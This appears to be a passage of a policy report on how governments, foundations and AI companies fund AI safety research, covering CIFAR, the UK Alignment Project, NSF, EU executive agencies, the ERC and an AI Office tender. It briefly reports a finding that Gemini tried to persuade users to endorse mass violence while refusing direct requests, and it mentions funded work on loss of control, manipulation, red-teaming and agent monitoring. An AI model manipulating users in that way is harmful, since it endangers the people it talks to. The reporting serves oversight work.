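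The law requires ISED to evaluate its funding to CIFAR every five years. The 2022 and 2025 evaluations were broadly favourable, but neither covers the safety programme, and the ministry's own audit and evaluation branch carried out both. The 2022 evaluators acknowledged that many interviewees ran the programmes or benefited from them, and that some of the data researchers had reported to CIFAR contained double-counting and implausibly high values. The 2025 evaluation, which covered CIFAR and similar bodies, found that they had largely met their reporting duties, though using several organisations caused some duplication and raised the cost of oversight. The last evaluation of CIFAR itself was published in May 2022, so the next is due around 2027 and could cover the safety grants while ISED still has time to change the agreement.

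### More money in 2026

On 4 June 2026 the government published a new AI strategy with another C$50 million for CAISI, doubling its original budget. ISED's *Question Period Note* (2026) lists the uses of the money as tracking new risks, technical research and evaluating the transparency of AI models, but does not divide it among CIFAR, the National Research Council and the ministry. The strategy also funds about 70 more CIFAR chairs, according to McLauchlan's *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (2026). That would raise the number of chairs by about half and increase the share of likely applicants who already depend on CIFAR.

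The government's recent plans for CAISI lean towards testing and standards. Canada and Britain renewed their agreement on AI security in October. ISED's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) promises that the two countries will share information on new models and work on common standards, and says they may also exchange staff and coordinate evaluations. It does not mention joint research grants or the Alignment Project, although the four Canadian teams will need to know early in 2027 whether they have a second year of funding.

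## Foundations and AI companies as partners in public funds

CIFAR's C$1 million for the Alignment Project went into a fund that AI companies and private foundations also support. Partnerships like this give a ministry more money to award, but they bring in donors with their own aims. When a company or foundation pays into a fund that a public body runs, the usual roles are reversed, with the donor delegating and the public body acting as the intermediary.

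### A foundation pays and a public agency chooses

The clearest example is a programme of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main public funder of basic computer science in the United States. In its 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, the agency planned to spend $20 million over two years on ways to guarantee the safety of systems that use machine learning. Its partners were Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the programme. If the partners gave nothing more, taxpayers were to supply the other three-quarters.

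NSF ran the peer review and made every award decision. The partners could observe the review and see information about the proposals, the panels' summaries, and the reviews without the reviewers' names. They also received the annual and final reports on each project. Their employees could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators or by writing a letter of support.

The partners had more room for influence before the call opened. NSF described the programme as building on their "joint goals", and some of the call's terms match Open Philanthropy's concern with advanced AI. The call listed "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the failures to prevent, and it invited work on reverse-engineering the internal logic of trained models. It also excluded projects that would make systems safer only as a side effect of improving their general performance. Without that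 rule, almost any machine-learning project could have qualified. There is no public record of who proposed these terms.

The National Science Foundation's *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies* lists 11 projects. Two are clearly about generative AI. A Harvard team is developing checks and fail-safes to keep these systems behaving as intended, and a team from UCLA and Illinois is writing algorithms that assess and enforce safety constraints on their output. Most of the others concern robots, self-driving cars, power grids and similar systems. For example, University of Virginia researchers are generating rare but realistic traffic situations in which a car's software might fail.

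This is useful safety research, but little of it is alignment research on the advanced systems that Open Philanthropy worried about. NSF kept to the terms of the call, which explicitly covered autonomous vehicles and machines. It drew on eligible computer scientists at American universities and non-profits, many of whom worked on robots and control systems. A foundation that delegates to a public agency also gets the agency's usual applicants and reviewers, with their interests. The result is drift, this time away from the private donor's aims.

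The partnership may still have been a good deal for Open Philanthropy. If NSF would not otherwise have spent its $15 million on AI safety, the foundation's $5 million brought in three times as much public money. The foundation added only its own $5 million if NSF would have funded similar projects anyway.

The call had two deadlines, in May 2023 and January 2024, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) has since archived it. NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, which is close to the $10 million planned for a single year, so the projects probably all came from one round. The partnership produced one or two rounds of grants, and NSF did not make it a permanent programme.

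### Who paid for the Alignment Project

The Alignment Project had much more varied backers. It opened in July 2025 with over £15 million, and its first partners included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences (the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy), UKRI, ARIA, and the Canadian bodies. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced an increase to £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, nearly half of the new money and about a fifth of the total.

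The British government has not published how much of the £27 million is public money, but the known gifts set an upper limit. Subtracting OpenAI's share leaves £21.4 million. At the launch, the UK government announced up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon. If the total includes these credits in full, the public share is at most £16.4 million. It is probably lower, since Microsoft, Anthropic and the foundations may have given money too. Among the public bodies, CIFAR contributed C$1 million (roughly £0.5 million), but the amounts from DSIT, UKRI, ARIA and the Australian government are unpublished.

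In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Narayan (2026) called the project "a funding consortium distributing up to £27m" but did not say how much each funder contributed. OpenAI has disclosed more about its contribution than the ministry that led the fund has about its own. Publishing the breakdown would be easy and would let Parliament judge what it had bought.

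Some of OpenAI's money also passes through an intermediary before it reaches a laboratory. OpenAI says that Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit that sets up and runs science funds for donors, is helping to administer the grant, but does not explain what this involves or what it costs. A non-profit between a company and a ministry could keep the company at a distance from the researchers, or it could simply handle the paperwork.

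OpenAI said it chose AISI partly because AISI was already running a grantmaking process and had a large pool of expert-reviewed proposals. OpenAI didn't need to write a call for proposals or recruit reviewers, and AISI did most of the work of choosing projects.

### What it means for each funder to score

AISI let each funder score full proposals by its own criteria. How much this matters depends on how a funder uses its scores.

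Suppose a panel ranks ten proposals of equal cost and the fund can afford six. A donor then offers to pay for two more. If the donor follows the ranking, the top eight get funding. If it instead scores the proposals itself and chooses the third and the tenth, the fund no longer has to pay for the third and can afford the seventh. The top seven and the tenth then get funding, so the only effect of the donor's choice is that the tenth replaces the eighth. If the donor had chosen any two of the top eight, the same eight would have received funding as under the ranking, even if the donor's name appeared on two of them.

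All four of CIFAR's awards went to researchers in Canada, which shows a funder applying its own condition. AISI also told companies that only certain funders would consider them. Open conditions like these are easy to understand. A private "relevance" score is harder to check, and AISI did not identify each project's funder when it announced the awards.

OpenAI promised not to influence selection, which amounts to behaving like the donor who follows the ranking. It wrote that its money would increase the number of "already-vetted, high-quality projects" the current round could support. The promise is compatible with AISI's rule because a funder can choose not to use a right it has. But the promise rests on OpenAI's word alone and doesn't cover other funders.

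The timing supports the promise, because AISI had published its research priorities and received the full proposals months before OpenAI's gift became public. OpenAI could not have shaped the topics as a donor unless talks began very early. But Anthropic and Amazon were partners from the start, and the launch announcement included no similar promise from them.

OpenAI was also connected to the fund before it gave any money. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported at the launch that one of the fund's expert advisers, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, sat on OpenAI's board. Another adviser, Sydney Levine, was a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind. The advisers guide the fund's research focus, but under AISI's published procedure they have no part in judging proposals.

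The same problem can arise when no company is involved. Bengio advises the fund, and his non-profit, LawZero, won one of its grants. The AI Security Institute promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage onwards, and there is no sign that he influenced the award. But someone who helps choose the topics can benefit without scoring a proposal, and in a field this small, good advisers with nothing to gain would be hard to find.

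### A public agency as one partner among several

In June 2026 ARIA joined a funding call that its private partners largely run. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million with Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation (a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems), with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. The partners expect large numbers of AI agents from different organisations to negotiate and trade with one another. Groups of agents may behave in ways that tests of single models do not reveal.

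The call funds researchers to build realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces, or to study how abilities and failures emerge in groups of agents. It also funds stress tests of the protocols by which agents establish identity and reputation, and work on ways to monitor and control agents already in use. Grants come in two tiers, up to $300,000 and up to $1 million, for one or two years.

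Schmidt Sciences manages the operations. The partners consider applications jointly, and whichever one funds a project can add conditions, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. For example, Schmidt Sciences caps overheads such as buildings and administration at 10% of a project it funds. It also funds large projects through a series of one-year gifts, without guaranteeing the later years. Applicants therefore have to plan their budgets before they know whose terms will apply.

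None of the partners' announcements states how much money ARIA is contributing. Its visible contribution is intellectual. The call draws on three papers, one each from Google DeepMind, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA. In its paper, the thesis of its Scaling Trust programme, ARIA argues that agents need a secure way to make contracts with each other without middlemen. Google DeepMind also described the call as advancing that programme. A sizeable payment should eventually appear in ARIA's quarterly disclosures, but at the launch taxpayers could not tell what their money was paying for.

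ARIA can gain from such a call even if it pays little, because it can attract researchers to its subject without running another competition. In return, it gives up some control. Companies cannot lead projects in this call, although ARIA can fund companies directly under its own contracts. A university outside the United States that wins a grant may have to wait up to 90 days while an outside service checks that it counts as a charity under American law. This Schmidt Sciences rule could delay a grant to a British university even though a British agency backs the call.

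Hassabis advises ARIA, and it is unclear how ARIA's rules on advisers apply to a call that another organisation manages. Clifford's job at Anthropic raises a similar question.

### What companies could influence

The three programmes gave their donors quite different opportunities.

| | NSF programme | Alignment Project | Multi-agent call |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies among the backers | None | OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon | Google DeepMind |
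| Source of the topics | Call based on goals shared with the donors | AISI's list, with outside advisers | Papers by three of the partners |
| Choice of projects | NSF alone | Panel and selection board, with optional scoring by each funder | Partners jointly |
| Terms for researchers | NSF's | Vary by funder | Vary by funder |

A company has most to gain by influencing the topics, because it can then steer a field without rejecting any proposals. The multi-agent call is the most exposed to this influence. Research on how agents from many companies behave together is valuable, but it also suits developers because it directs attention away from the faults of any one company's model. ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation had raised similar concerns in their own papers, which is some evidence that the topic is more than Google's preference. The partners also ask applicants whether commercial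 interests would be likely to solve the problem anyway. If they apply that test strictly, they will avoid funding work that Google or its competitors would do themselves.

Computing credits are a less obvious influence on research. Transformer reported that Anthropic and Amazon would supply computing to the Alignment Project, and the AI Security Institute lists credits for AI developers' APIs among the fund's benefits. A team with free access to one company's model will tend to study that model, which could help the company by giving it free testing or embarrass it if the team finds problems. Credits may also draw researchers towards experiments and away from theory, which needs less computing. The fund limited both effects by using several suppliers and offering dedicated hardware to projects that needed it for security or safety.

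Publication is the most sensitive point. When applicants asked whether funders would have to approve their papers, the AI Security Institute (AISI) answered that any restrictions would depend on the source of the money and the type of project. It advised them to clarify requirements with the funder before releasing results. A team studying a donor's model could therefore have to give the developer early warning of its results or, in the worst case, a veto over publishing them. AISI could have ruled this out with one sentence saying that no donor may delay or block a publication.

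Recipients must give the Alignment Project a licence, which it can also pass on to others. The Alignment Project is the name of a coalition, and AISI does not explain in its answers whether the companies in it can use the licence. This matters little for published theory but a great deal for a tool that a start-up hopes to sell.

No evidence has emerged that a donor changed a decision in any of these programmes, but this is only modest reassurance because outsiders could not easily detect such influence. Interference would be easier to notice at NSF, which sends every applicant the full reviews, without the reviewers' names, and an explanation of the decision. Applicants rejected at the first stage of the Alignment Project got no individual feedback, so they could not easily have told a doubtful rejection from a sound one.

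The projects that AISI chose to describe in its announcement are on a new kind of AI system, economic theory and the mathematics of training. None of them mainly tests a donor's product. Companies could have steered the fund towards harmless subjects, but the dates make it more likely that AISI followed its own taste for theory. A donor can also influence a field by choosing which fund to support. OpenAI could read AISI's priorities before it gave, and had no need to change an agenda it already liked.

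A larger risk comes from AISI testing the models of companies that also back its fund, because it depends on their goodwill for access. The donations pay for outside research, not AISI's testing, but they give AISI another reason to avoid offending the companies. A ministry could reduce this risk by having a research council or another agency collect the companies' money, which either could do as easily as AISI.

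Research that embarrasses a developer can lead it to improve its models. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused direct requests for the same material. Google then built its own tests for manipulation and reduced how often Gemini complied on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge, which advises donors and runs charitable funds, has since given FAR.AI's team $500,000, so it has an interest in presenting the work as a success. But a fund that let Google approve publications could easily have lost or delayed a result like this.

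### An independent manager that closed

AI companies have also funded researchers through an independent manager. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropists, including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The fund has more than $10 million and lists no government donors. It pays mainly for new ways to evaluate AI models and test them against attacks, so the research bears directly on the companies' products.

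The companies' joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, hired the Meridian Institute, an American non-profit, to run the fund with help from an advisory committee. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* described Meridian as administering the fund independently. But Meridian was never fully separate from the companies. The Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) explained that Meridian would draw on their technical and operational expertise. An administrator that cannot judge a test of a new model has to ask people who can, and many of them work for the companies that make the models.

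In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The arrangement that kept the companies away from the grants had lasted about 20 months, and it ended because the manager went out of business. The Forum may be choosing projects well, and it selected a later group of grantees from more than 100 proposals. But its members now control, through their own association, a fund meant to support independent research on their models.

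If a ministry contracts out the management of its grants and the contractor fails, the work returns to the ministry, which may have delegated it because it lacked the staff. The contract can reduce the damage by requiring the contractor to hand over its records and by naming a replacement in advance. A ministry is also safer hiring one of several competing contractors than depending on a single small non-profit.

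### Coefficient Giving as a rival

Private donors do not have to work through a public fund. Coefficient Giving's $160 million for Resolution, the organisation that AISI's former chief scientist co-founded, is more than four times everything the Alignment Project has awarded. Of this, $108 million is certain, which is itself about three times the size of the Alignment Project. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs.

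| | Alignment Project | Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Total | £27 million (about $36 million) | Up to $160 million |
| Recipients | 60 projects, about $600,000 each on average | One organisation, which can regrant a small part |
| How recipients were found | Open call with over 800 applications | Direct talks |
| Time to a decision | About 14 weeks planned, from opening the call | Six weeks from the first conversation |
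| Funders | Governments, companies and foundations | One foundation |

Coefficient Giving's six weeks are impressive, but it was judging one team with a public record and did not have to compare that team with 800 others. A British ministry would have had to justify awarding about £120 million without competition to an organisation that the ministry's own former officials had just set up. That scrutiny slows a ministry down and would probably have stopped this grant, whether or not it was a good idea.

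The large sum also makes it harder for a public fund to compete for researchers. Resolution pays well above university and non-profit norms, and it can buy the computing its research needs. A ministry can hardly match this with slightly larger grants. It has a better chance of attracting researchers Resolution doesn't hire, such as economists or mathematicians with university posts who want to spend part of their time on alignment.

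Private money is not necessarily steadier than public money. The Alignment Project lapsed after one round, but its grants were spread over 60 projects with several funders. Resolution depends entirely on Coefficient Giving for now, and could lose all its funding after the current grant if Coefficient Giving changes its mind. Resolution hopes to attract a mixture of funders later, and mentions the OpenAI Foundation and the money that Anthropic's stock market listing could release to donors. If that happens, much of the philanthropy in this field will come from the rising value of AI companies, and the distinction between foundation money and company money will mean less.

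Philanthropists also pay for things that public bodies cannot do. Besides the FAR.AI grant, which pays for evaluations for the EU's AI Office, Founders Pledge gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling and publicity to defend the country's AI safety institutions. Founders Pledge argued that political support for these institutions had weakened and that rebuilding them would cost far more than defending them. AISI could hardly spend its own budget campaigning for itself. But a public institute that relies on donors for political protection has a reason to keep them happy, even if they never give it money.

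Resolution could become an intermediary as well as a rival, because it plans to regrant money to good alignment research elsewhere and to infrastructure that the field shares. It calls the budget small but has not stated the amount. A ministry that has lost its own experts could add public money to that budget and get the judgement of people who once ran the government's fund. The ministry would first need to settle the conflicts, because Resolution would be choosing among researchers it also wants to hire, and its only other funder would be a foundation that the ministry cannot direct.

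## The European Commission: from private contractors to executive agencies

A government that delegated its grants to an outside body would have to supervise that body with its remaining staff. The European Commission, the EU's executive, did this badly in the 1990s. It had more programmes than its staff could run, so it hired private contractors, and a scandal over one of the contracts helped force the whole Commission to resign in 1999. It then developed executive agencies, public bodies that it creates and controls, to do much of the work.

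### The office that ran Leonardo da Vinci

In 1995 the Commission launched Leonardo da Vinci, a vocational training programme with about 620 million ecus over five years. (The ecu was the EU's accounting currency, which the euro replaced at one for one.) The directorate-general in charge, the Commission's equivalent of a ministry, would normally have run the programme itself, but it had too few staff and could find none elsewhere in the Commission. It therefore held a competition for a "technical assistance office", a private organisation that would process applications under contract. Agenor, a French company controlled by a non-profit provider of management training, won a five-year contract, renewable annually.

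Several thousand proposals arrived every year. Agenor helped take them through checks and evaluations, and the Commission then selected about 750 projects. On paper the Commission kept tight control. Agenor needed its approval for the work programme, the budget, new managers and purchases of more than 10,000 ecus, and had to let the Commission's auditors inspect its accounts.

The Committee of Independent Experts' *First report on allegations regarding fraud, mismanagement and nepotism* (1999), which covers several Commission programmes, includes the auditors' allegations that the office largely served its own people. Nearly all the printing went to a firm with three employees that seemed to have no other client. Large purchases required three quotes, but invoices came in amounts small enough to avoid the rule. The head of administration wrote herself cheques for 1.5 million Belgian francs,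 about €37,000, which she called an advance. After she had gone, the director gave her job to his wife, who had been head of the selection process, and his future daughter-in-law took his wife's former post.

These sums were small beside the programme's budget, and the effect on the choice of projects matters more to a research funder. Members of an expert group that Agenor had set up held contracts under the programme, and members of Agenor's board took part in projects. The auditors also found a list of projects that had the direct support of the private office of Édith Cresson, the commissioner in charge. Agenor seems to have applied the eligibility rules arbitrarily. Its insiders and Cresson's staff could both influence the selection, and this was probably harder to see in a contractor's office than it would have been in a ministry.

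### Four years of warnings

In 1994, before the Commission signed the contract, its internal auditors had found signs of double invoicing in an earlier programme that Agenor ran. By December 1997 two audits of the Leonardo office had reported missing documents, conflicts of interest and suspicious invoices. The auditors wanted the Commission's financial controllers and its anti-fraud unit to see the findings. Those two services agreed on an official audit in February 1998, and its draft of July 1998 confirmed most of the allegations.

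The directorate-general did not dispute the draft, but it had no plan for running the programme without Agenor. In September 1998 its head and the Commission's financial controllers discussed ending the contract. He feared for the programme's continuity, so they agreed to extend the contract by four months and monitor it more closely. The Commission ended the contract in February 1999, more than four years after the first warning.

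The directorate-general lacked staff rather than information. It had hired Agenor for that reason, and the same shortage meant it could neither watch the office closely nor take the work back. The auditors called its control "form over substance" and wrote that it was "not always clear who is controlling whom". A right to approve every senior appointment achieves little if nobody in the ministry has time to find out about the candidates. A ministry that contracts out its grants therefore needs enough staff to replace the contractor, or at least to run the programme while it looks for another.

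The European Parliament was among the last to find out. On 5 November 1998 it adopted its position on the programme's successor without having seen the audits. Sue Waddington, the member responsible, had received an anonymous warning ten days earlier and asked Jacques Santer, the Commission's president, to assure her that it was unfounded. He replied that an audit had raised questions about "certain aspects" of the programme's management. The Committee of Independent Experts judged his answer so evasive as to be misleading. In December Parliament received the audit report, and a Commission official, Paul van Buitenen, sent most of the findings to the leader of its Green group.

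The Committee published its report, which also dealt with tourism, humanitarian aid and nuclear safety, on 15 March 1999. The whole Commission resigned soon afterwards (European Institute of Public Administration [EIPA], 1999). The Agenor case is weak evidence of how often contractors fail, because the Committee chose it after audits had already found trouble. The Committee would still accept private contractors if the essential public function stayed in public hands, the contract imposed strict duties, and the authority supervised effectively. German ministries still hire project management agencies to run their programmes, but the Commission chose to set up executive agencies.

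### What an executive agency may do

The Commission had 126 technical assistance offices in 2000, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Delegating implementing tasks to executive agencies* (2009). Members of Parliament had complained of vague tasks, weak control and programme money spent on contractors' overheads. The Commission phased the offices out, taking some programmes back and running them largely with contract staff, ending others, and replacing six of the offices with executive agencies. Under a reform plan of 2000, work could move outside the Commission only if the move was more efficient, left political choices in the Commission, and was not justified by a shortage of staff alone.

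The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 58/2003* (2003) is the legal basis for executive agencies. An executive agency is a separate legal entity with a fixed lifetime, which the Commission can extend. It can manage projects from beginning to end, award and sign grants, pay the recipients, and collect information the Commission needs for policy. It cannot take on tasks that need "discretionary powers in translating political choices into action".

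If the EU wanted to spend €50 million on ways for people to oversee AI systems, the Commission would decide the amount, the subject and the broad rules. The agency could publish the call, recruit outside evaluators, sign the agreements and check the reports. If there were too few good proposals to use the €50 million, the agency could tell the Commission, but it could not move the money to another field the way ARIA moved its £18 million.

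The boundary is less clear when a choice is both scientific and political. Whether to favour mathematical theory or tests of existing models depends on evidence about both, but also on how soon the public wants results and how much risk of failure it will accept. Under the regulation, the Commission makes most such choices, because an agency's work programme must follow the Commission's plans.

This rule limits how far an executive agency can close the expertise gap. In the model of delegation set out earlier, a ministry that delegates only the processing and keeps the choice of direction has the same loss as before, unless it gets good advice elsewhere. An executive agency therefore does more to fix a shortage of staff than a lack of expertise.

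The Commission also appoints the five members of the agency's steering committee, normally for two years, and a director from among its own officials, normally for four. It can dismiss the director early, and it approves the annual work programme. Grant money stays in the EU budget, and the agency receives a separate subsidy for its running costs. The agency must be based where the Commission's departments are. Its steering committee needs the Commission's agreement to accept money from a foundation or company, so an agency could not build a pooled fund like the Alignment Project on its own.

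Outsiders have more ways to check an executive agency than to check ARIA. The EU's law on access to documents applies to the agency, and the Commission's internal auditor, the EU's anti-fraud office and the Court of Auditors can all inspect it. Anyone directly harmed by a decision has a month to ask the Commission to review whether it was legal. The Commission has two months to answer, and the complainant can then go to court. A rejected grant applicant could use this route if the agency had broken its own rules, but not just to get a second scientific opinion.

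Before it creates an agency, the Commission must carry out a cost-benefit analysis. The Commission identifies the tasks to move and estimates the savings, the effect on its own staff, and the costs of coordinating and checking the agency. It must also consider whether the agency would be more flexible, have simpler procedures and be closer to the people who receive the money, and whether the Commission would keep enough know-how itself. An outside evaluation, with a new cost-benefit analysis, takes place after the agency's first three years and every three years after that. If the agency is no longer worth its cost, the Commission must close it.

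### Cheaper staff and faster payments

The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, reviewed the first six agencies in 2008 and published its findings in 2009. The agencies were to manage nearly €28 billion in programmes from 2007 to 2013 and had 1,339 authorised posts in 2009. About 70% of the posts were for contract staff, who have fewer rights and lower pay than permanent officials. At the Commission's average rates, an official cost €122,000 a year and a contract worker €64,000.

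If a programme needs 100 people and the Commission fills every post with an official, the staff cost €12.2 million a year. An agency with 75 contract workers and 25 officials costs €7.85 million. But the agency also needs support staff, such as an accountant and an internal auditor, and the Commission needs people to supervise it. The Commission put these functions at 13–14% of the agencies' staff. Fourteen more officials would add €1.7 million, which leaves a saving of about €2.6 million, or just over a fifth of the cost of using only officials.

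If the programme needs only 40 people but the agency still requires those 14 additional posts, both options cost about €4.9 million. Some of the additional work would shrink with the programme, but every agency needs a director, an accountant, an auditor and a data protection supervisor. The Court likewise found that corrected cost-benefit analyses would still have favoured every agency except perhaps the smallest, the public health agency, which had 50 posts. A small alignment programme would save money by delegating to an agency only if it joined an existing one.

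At the same rates, staff for all six agencies cost roughly €105 million a year, or about 2.6% of the money they managed. That percentage excludes supervisors in the Commission. It also somewhat understates the staff costs of grant-making, because one of the agencies handled €8 billion of transport infrastructure projects with 99 people. The agency that ran the European Research Council's grants had 300 posts for €7.5 billion over seven years.

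The Court could not verify the Commission's savings, because the Commission had no reliable record of how many people had done the work before. The Court still thought the savings were considerable. One agency's contract staff cost about 10% more than the standard rate, because the agencies needed people more senior than the Commission's average contract worker.

The clearest gains were in speed, and the Court gave figures for the public health programme.

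| Task | Days under the Commission | Days under the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating proposals and agreeing contracts | 345 | 219 |
| Paying recipients | 503 | 91 |
| Approving technical and financial reports | 90 | 42 |

The Court attributed the improvement to specialisation. People who handle the same kind of grant every day get quicker, and the agencies also simplified their forms and procedures. Another agency moved applications online and made more use of flat-rate payments, which need less checking. But the public health figures probably overstate the benefit of the agency's legal form. When the Commission closed the contractor's office that had helped to run the public health programme, it did not have enough people to take over the work and payments fell behind, so part of the improvement must have come from having enough staff.

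The EU has since written deadlines for awarding grants into law. Horizon Europe, its research programme for 2021 to 2027, gives the Commission and its agencies five months from the closing date to tell applicants the result and eight months to sign the grant agreements. The European Research Council may take longer. By that standard, the old public health programme would have been more than three months late, and the agency that replaced it would have been about three weeks early. Legal deadlines help applicants plan, but meeting them doesn't show how well an agency chose projects.

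The six agencies took, or expected to take, between 12 and about 24 months to become fully operational, and appointing a director alone took eight months on average. The Commission had forecast three to six months for the public health agency, which needed more than 24. The Alignment Project opened its call and lapsed in less time than that. The agencies had hoped to attract highly qualified specialists, but they drew on the Commission's own lists of candidates and often offered lower grades. The education and culture agency filled gaps with about 55 temporary workers a year.

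### Staff shortages again, and loose supervision

The Court mainly criticised the Commission's motives for creating the agencies. The Commission had done so mostly because it was short of staff, although its own reform plan said this was not a sufficient reason. The agencies' running costs came out of programme budgets and didn't count towards the limit on the Commission's administrative spending, so creating agencies was an easy way around that limit. The cost-benefit analysis for a transport programme openly gave the lack of staff as the reason for delegating. The Court found no analysis that had advised against creating an agency, though the Commission did drop at least one proposed agency after weighing other arguments.

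Ten years after Agenor, the Commission's supervision of its agencies was still weak. The Commission sets an agency's goals mainly through an annual work programme. The education and culture agency got approval for its 2007 and 2008 programmes only at the end of the year each covered, and got none for 2006. The agencies' 2008 programmes had between 52 and 109 indicators each. Most counted tasks and workload, few measured results, and none related results to the resources used. Annual reports mostly covered spending and payment delays.

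The Court found no case like Agenor among the agencies, which had Commission officials in charge and independent auditors who could intervene. The Commission's knowledge of what its programmes achieved had changed least.

The regular evaluations continued. When the Commission prepared its programmes for 2021 to 2027, it drew on a common evaluation of the agencies that had again found shortcomings, according to a Commission text on Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation. The Commission and the agencies drew up action plans, and the Commission did a new cost-benefit analysis of the agencies' role. It did not return to private offices, so it evidently still thought the agencies worth having.

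### Scientists who set their own strategy

The European Research Council (ERC) uses an executive agency very differently. The EU founded it in 2007 to fund researchers' own ideas in every field, with scientific excellence as the criterion. The Commission and the member states set the agenda for most of Horizon Europe, but a Scientific Council of researchers decides the ERC's work programme, its types of grant and the budget for each. "It's the Scientific Council, and nobody else who sets that," the ERC's president, Maria Leptin, told the research policy news outlet Science|Business. The executive agency organises the calls and reviews, signs the agreements and pays the grants.

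The scientists make the choices that need expertise, and the agency's staff do the administration and answer to the Commission for the money. In principle, this closes the expertise gap without giving scientists control of the accounts. But the Commission still appoints the members of the Scientific Council, and the agency must follow the Commission's financial and staff rules. A change in those rules can affect the scientists' work even if they keep their right to set strategy.

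In 2009 a panel led by Vaira Vīķe-Freiberga, a former president of Latvia, reviewed the ERC for the Commission. It praised the scientific programme but found that the Commission's rules and practices did not suit managing frontier research, and it wanted a distinguished scientist to run the administration. The Commission replied by promising improvements but kept the executive agency. It had a reasonable argument for this, because EU law makes the Commission responsible for the budget whoever chooses the projects.

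The same argument returned in 2025. In July the Commission proposed a research programme for 2028 to 2034 that would shorten the ERC president's term. Policy experts warned that this would increase control from above, according to Science|Business' *Experts defend ERC from Commission overreach in FP10*. The Commission appoints the president, so a shorter term would let it choose somebody else sooner. A shorter term might also make the job less attractive to leading scientists, who have to leave their laboratories to do it.

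The Scientific Council took a more measured view. In October 2025 its members noted that the proposal kept most of the ERC's mission and governance, according to minutes published by the ERC (2025). They were concerned that it would end administrative support for the vice-presidents and extend the Commission's corporate policies to the ERC. Member states had already objected to the second change. The vice-presidents could still vote on strategy without administrative support, but scientists who prepare that strategy alongside a university job need help to do it properly.

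Two members of the European Parliament, Christian Ehler and René Repasi, took the scientists' side in draft reports on the proposal. The drafts would bring back provisions that strengthen the Scientific Council and the president's role, according to ERA Portal Austria (2026). Times Higher Education's *MEPs’ changes to Horizon successor ‘a move in right direction’* describes Ehler's emphasis on the ERC's autonomy. Repasi's draft concerns a Council decision, for which the member states' governments need Parliament's opinion but not its consent. In comments circulated by the Council of the European Union, Ireland insisted that excellence must remain the sole criterion for ERC grants.

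Leptin and her colleagues at the ERC also want it to become a permanent EU body, which would be a more credible commitment to its independence than rules that the EU rewrites every seven years. According to Science|Business, the closest model is the European Institute of Innovation and Technology, which has its own board and regulation but operates within the EU's research programmes. Ehler, otherwise an ally, gave the idea a mixed response. For now, the Commission still appoints the members of the Scientific Council. In November 2026 it named three new members and renewed five, while the Scientific Council elected two vice-presidents itself, according to the ERC (2026).

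The ERC's panels can recognise a good mathematician or computer scientist, and no minister can tell them to favour a friend. The drawback for alignment research is that the ERC does not reserve money for subjects that governments consider urgent. The ERC Scientific Council (2024) described its grants as a complement to "traditional top-down approaches". An alignment researcher can win one by proposing an excellent project, but competes with everyone else in the discipline. A government that wanted to be sure of spending €50 million on alignment would have to set the subject itself, and could then let a council of scientists choose projects within it as freely as the ERC does.

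### Who runs the EU's AI calls

Most of the EU's grants for AI research come from the part of Horizon Europe where the Commission and the member states choose the topics. The European Health and Digital Executive Agency runs many of the calls on digital technology. Alignment researchers can apply when a topic fits their work, but the agency cannot add a topic when its staff notice a gap. The people who need to understand alignment research therefore work mainly in the Commission's policy departments.

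One of those departments is the AI Office, which the Commission set up in 2024. It enforces the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. It can monitor companies, evaluate their models for risks to the whole EU, and ask them to reduce those risks. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability. In 2025 the Commission decided to buy some of the technical evidence it needs for this work.

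### The AI Office's €9 million tender

The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) is the tender notice for this purchase of "technical assistance for AI safety". The Commission divided the work into six lots, each open to separate bids. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025) lists the lots' values.

| Lot | Subject | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | €1.8 million |
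| 2 | Cyber-attacks | €2 million |
| 3 | Loss of control over AI systems | €1.8 million |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation of people | €1.2 million |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination and threats to free speech | €1.2 million |
| 6 | Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million |

For each of the five risks, the contractor holds workshops with the AI Office to work out how harm might happen and which results should cause alarm. It then adapts existing tests and builds new ones that the Commission keeps private, presumably so that companies can't train their models to pass them. It also writes a standard procedure for assessing the risk and regularly briefs the AI Office on new models and incidents. The AI Office can order further studies, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

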